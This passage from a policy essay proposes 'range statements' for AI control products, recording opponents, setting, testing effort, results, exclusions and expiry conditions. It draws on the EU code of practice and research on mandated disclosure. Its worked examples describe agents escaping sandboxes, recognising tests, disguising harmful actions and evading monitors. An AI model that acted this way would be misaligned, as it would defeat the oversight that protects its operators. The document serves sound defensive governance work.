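Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe. A press release that mentioned only "an AAL-3 audit" would leave out the more important part of the result, which is the auditor's conclusion about the safeguards. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could all get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

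The levels apply to developers, so a vendor could not claim one for its monitor, but the same kind of information would be useful for a monitor. A perfect score after two weeks of outside testing is much weaker evidence than the same score after six months in which the testers could read the monitor's code and adapt their attacks to it.

### Claims that lapse

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to creating a legal duty to state expiry conditions. It is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU finalised in July 2025 (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). A company that signs the chapter must report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions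 under which that justification "would no longer hold".

The company must update the report when it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. The code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities, and a serious incident with a similar model. New tools or more computing power can count as a change in ability, even if the model stays the same. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

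Signing is voluntary, though, and the chapter doesn't cover vendors of control products. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations behind it. The AI Office receives the full report while the public gets at most a summary, so a business choosing a monitor might never see the conditions.

Brundage and colleagues similarly want each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may switch on a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model.

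### The range statement, field by field

None of these sources proposes a range statement for AI control products, so the table below is a synthesis. Its last column shows which parts have a precedent.

| Field | What the vendor would publish | Overclaim it would prevent | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Model versions, their measured abilities, and whether they tried to evade the product | Presenting a test on weak agents as protection against all agents | NIJ's named ammunition, adapted to AI |
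| Setting | Tasks, tools, network access, number of agents, and the product's version and configuration | Advertising a result from one kind of work for every kind | Brundage and colleagues' warning about changed configurations |
| Tester's effort | Who tested, who paid, how long it took, and whether attackers could adapt | Passing off an easy or in-house test as a rigorous independent one | The AALs |
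| Results | Attempts, failures and false alarms for each model and kind of attack | Claiming "100%" from a small sample, or an "accuracy" that hides how much harmless work the product blocks | Synthesis |
| Exclusions | Likely uses for which the vendor has no evidence | Letting silence imply protection | Synthesis |
| Expiry conditions | Events after which the result no longer counts | Quoting a true result after it has gone out of date | The EU code, and Brundage and colleagues |

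A vendor's list of the models it tested against should include what each one could do with the product switched off. If an agent fails to escape from a sandbox, the sandbox may be strong or the agent may be incompetent. The vendor can check by putting the same agent in a weaker sandbox. If the agent can't escape from that either, a perfect score against it is little evidence that the product works.

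No list of exclusions can name every untested use, so the simplest rule is to count anything outside the published opponents and setting as untested. The exclusions field then needs to name only the uses a buyer is most likely to assume are covered, such as running hundreds of agents together.

An expiry condition must name an event that the customer can observe. "A significantly more capable model" is too vague, since the vendor and the customer could disagree for months about whether a model qualifies. "Any new model version" is clear, but it might require a full test every few weeks. A vendor could instead run a short check on each new version and repeat the full test when a model passes a stated score on a named benchmark.

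### Rewriting "prevents agent escape"

Suppose an invented vendor advertises that its sandbox "prevents agent escape". The range statement behind that claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opponents | Model A, which solved 10 of 50 tasks on a public test of escape skills, and Model B, which solved 22. Testers told both to escape. |
| Setting | Version 3 of the sandbox in its default configuration, with one agent at a time, no internet access and an eight-hour limit |
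| Tester's effort | An outside firm, paid by the vendor, tested for three weeks and revised its instructions to the agents after each failure |
| Results | Model A escaped in 0 of 600 attempts and Model B in 3 of 300. The sandbox also blocked 40 of 2,000 legitimate actions. |
| Exclusions | Groups of agents that can communicate, and agents that persuade a person to help them |
| Expiry conditions | A model that solves more than 25 of the 50 tasks, a new version of the sandbox, or 12 months, whichever comes first |

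The vendor could no longer claim that the sandbox prevents escape, because Model B escaped three times. It could accurately claim that the sandbox stopped 297 of 300 attempts by Model B. If the attempts were independent, the true escape rate could be as high as 2.6% for Model B and 0.5% for Model A, at 95% confidence. Pooling the results would give three escapes in 900 attempts, or 0.33%, which would understate the risk for customers who use Model B, whose measured rate was 1%.

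Suppose a customer replaces Model B with Model C, which solves 38 of the 50 tasks. The claim expires for this customer on the same day. The old results still hold for Models A and B, but Model C should be listed as "not tested". The 1% figure can't be applied to it, though the sandbox hasn't necessarily failed. The customer could go back to Model B or give Model C only work in which an escape would do little harm. Protections that don't depend on the model, such as never giving the agent the password to the payment system, still apply.

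The vendor then repeats the 300 attempts with Model C. If 24 succeed, the measured escape rate is 8% and the true rate could be about 11%. The sandbox still stops more than nine attempts in ten, so it may well be worth having, but a customer who relied on the old figure would have underestimated the rate eightfold. If none succeeds, the vendor can say that the true rate is probably below 1% and raise its threshold from 25 tasks to 38. A vendor with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for revalidation, since it can widen a claim as well as narrow it.

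The threshold could also miss a change. A model that solved only 24 of the tasks might still be much better than Model B at recognising a test or getting help from another agent, so the short check for every new version is useful even when the score stays below the limit.

### Measuring a model the vendor cannot use

A vendor often can't test its product against the newest model until the developer releases that model. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months. If the developer doesn't release it, as happened at first with Claude Mythos Preview, the vendor may have no way to test against it.

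The developer is the obvious source of measurements, since it has the model and usually tests it before release, but it also wants to sell the model. A single score for general ability would not be enough for a vendor of monitors, because the games that Engels and colleagues ran suggested that a stronger model's advantage depends heavily on the task. The vendor would want separate results for escaping sandboxes, disguising harmful actions and recognising tests, each with the computing budget the developer allowed for the test.

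An outside evaluator could do the testing without either company revealing its secrets to the other. Under AAL-1, auditors can query several versions of a model and switch off some of its safety filters. A team with that access could run the vendor's product against an unreleased model and give the vendor only the results. Many start-ups could not afford the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit, but if one project of that size could test ten products, each vendor would pay $30,000 to $60,000.

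Regulators may also learn about model changes that vendors don't. Under the EU code, developers should tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well safeguards work. One of the code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. A vendor whose monitor depends on that reasoning needs the same warning. The AI Office could perhaps pass on a short notice without revealing anything else about the model, although the code doesn't provide for this.

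The safest default is to assume that a claim does not cover a new model until somebody has tested the product on it. But this rule gives developers power over vendors. A developer that sells its own guardrails could delay its competitors' access to a new model, leaving their products marked "not tested" while its own was up to date. Developers that sell control products should therefore give independent evaluators access on the same day as their own product teams.

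### Who could enforce it

Body armour shows how buyers can enforce a standard. According to Armor OS, police forces that want a government grant for vests must choose from NIJ's list of compliant products, and forces name the level they require when they invite bids, so a manufacturer that ignores the ratings loses sales. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence.

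| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Large buyers can start at once and demand a refund if a claim lapses | Small buyers usually have to accept the vendor's terms |
| Certifiers | Experts check the statement before buyers see it | A certifier may be reluctant to fail a paying client |
| Insurers | They can make cover depend on a current statement | They have little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
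| Public register | Anyone can see at once that a claim has lapsed | Somebody has to notice the event and update the entry |
| Law | It applies to frank and exaggerating vendors alike | Lawmakers are slow and may choose the wrong fields |

A contract works much better if many customers use the same clause. Suppose each customer pays $60,000 a year and may stop paying while the vendor's claim has lapsed, and the test needed to restore the claim costs $200,000. A vendor with one such customer would lose $5,000 a month, so it could put off the test for more than three years before the lost fees exceeded the cost. With 100 such customers, it would lose $500,000 a month, and the lost fees would exceed the cost in less than two weeks. A government department or trade association could write a model clause for everyone to copy.

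Insurers could use the same range statement to price policies. They would first have to decide whether to cover AI failures at all, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude such failures. A policy that covered an agent only while its controls had a current range statement would give the customer a reason to report a change of model. It could also leave a careless customer uninsured just when the agent became more dangerous, so a short grace period for retesting would be sensible.

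A register would be cheap and would help the other enforcers. It should list current claims as well as lapsed ones, because a vendor that had never tested its product would have a clean record if only lapsed certificates were listed. With current claims included, readers could tell that a missing product had no published evidence behind it. The register could also record which model each claim covers, so that a new model's release would not make older entries look worthless to customers who had not upgraded.

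Certifiers need supervision of their own. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke accreditation. For control products, such a body could repeat a sample of tests and check whether certifiers had suspended the claims that should have lapsed.

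A law requiring disclosure would be the strongest method because it would make every vendor publish the information, whereas current American rules only require vendors to hold evidence. But legislators would have to choose the required disclosure fields before anyone knew which ones buyers use. Buyers and certifiers could first try different versions in contracts and certificates, though small businesses would have little protection in the meantime.

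### Does mandatory disclosure work?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that laws requiring disclosure regularly fail. They found hundreds of these laws in just three American states and surveyed the research on whether such laws work. For a disclosure to help, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to read, understand and use them. For example, if 30% of buyers opened a statement of a product's tested range, half of those understood it, and half of those acted on it, the statement would change 7.5% of purchases.

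People also receive too many disclosures to read them all, however clear each one is. A small business that buys a monitor also gets loan terms, insurance policies and the conditions of every other program it uses. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm. Disclosure costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a $100,000 test works out at $5,000 per customer for a vendor with 20 customers and $50 for one with 2,000. Lawmakers may also feel they have solved a problem and never try anything better. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more strongly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

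The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure does seem to work. Their own article contains a good example, Los Angeles County's requirement that restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. The grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. A single letter is easy to understand, and the restaurants have a reason to improve even if many diners never look at it.

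The article also suggests the best defence of range statements. Ben-Shahar and Schneider direct their criticism at laws that give information to people facing an unfamiliar decision. They accept that people who make the same decision regularly become good at it, and that others often want advice more than data. An insurer that reads 200 range statements a year can learn to spot a weak test. It can then charge more to customers who use the product, even if those customers don't understand why the test was weak. Reviewers, auditors and large companies' purchasing departments could do similar work.

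This reply is convincing as long as ordinary customers get the product that the experts examined. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that sophisticated customers often obtain better terms, which everyone else helps to pay for. A bank might use a range statement to negotiate monthly tests, while a five-person company on the free version gets none. The vendor should therefore state the tested range for each version it offers. Experts could turn the results into short labels, like NIJ's, that a small buyer could understand, such as "tested against Model B, not Model C".

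### When a warning makes advice worse

One of the fields would show whether the vendor paid the tester, but research on conflicts of interest suggests that telling buyers this may not protect them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, warn that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

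The researchers divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict, the estimators learned about it.

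The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48. Advisers with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was hidden and $24.16 when it was disclosed, so disclosure led them to exaggerate more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice, or felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset this. With disclosure, their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69 and their pay fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, though the fall in pay was not quite statistically significant.

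The researchers tested the idea again with house prices and 261 participants. Advisers with a conflict again exaggerated more when they had to disclose it, suggesting $255,394 on average, compared with $236,137 without disclosure. The evidence that disclosure hurts people who receive the advice is less consistent. A later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found little or no support for such an effect, as did a direct replication by Sah in 2019.

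Unlike these warnings, a range statement also contains facts about the product. A buyer who learns that the tester used only Model A knows that the product wasn't tested on any other model, whereas an estimator who learned that his adviser wanted a high guess still didn't know how much to subtract. The students were also strangers playing for a few dollars, while a testing firm has a reputation to protect.

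The experiment is still a good reason not to treat disclosure of payment as a substitute for independence. A tester who discloses that the vendor paid might feel freer to choose easy attacks. It would be better to change who chooses and pays the tester, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

In another experiment in the dissertation, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the person who supplied the figure was trying to push their answers up or down. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. A buyer who sees "98% effective" in large type may likewise remember the 98% even after reading all the exclusions. The vendor should therefore put the model and setting in the same sentence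 as the number.

### Would published limits help attackers?

A detailed range statement could show an attacker, or an agent with internet access, which failures a product is most likely to miss. The monitor in the earlier example missed 7% of failures on average, but 25% of those in which the agent quietly stopped following its instructions. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on causing that kind of failure and escape detection more than three times as often as the average would suggest.

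Secrecy gives little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly, because they will find the weak point without being told. It helps more when a single failed attempt would expose the attacker. Most of a range statement, including the name of the tested model, the length of the test, the rate of false alarms and the expiry conditions, gives an attacker little help in defeating the product. "Not tested against Model C" might prompt an attacker to try Model C, but they would probably start with the strongest available model anyway.

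The EU code lets companies remove details from their public summaries if publishing them would make safeguards less effective. Brundage and colleagues also accept redacted public reports, as long as the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. A vendor could similarly share the breakdown by type of attack only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the successful attack methods only with the tester and the people who repair the product.

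The public still needs to know how bad the weakest area is. In the example, the vendor could publish the average miss rate of 7% and the worst category's rate of 25% without naming that category. A buyer would learn of a serious weakness that the average doesn't show, but an attacker would still have to find it. The vendor should state that it has withheld details, and an independent tester should confirm that publishing them would be dangerous. Otherwise a vendor could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.
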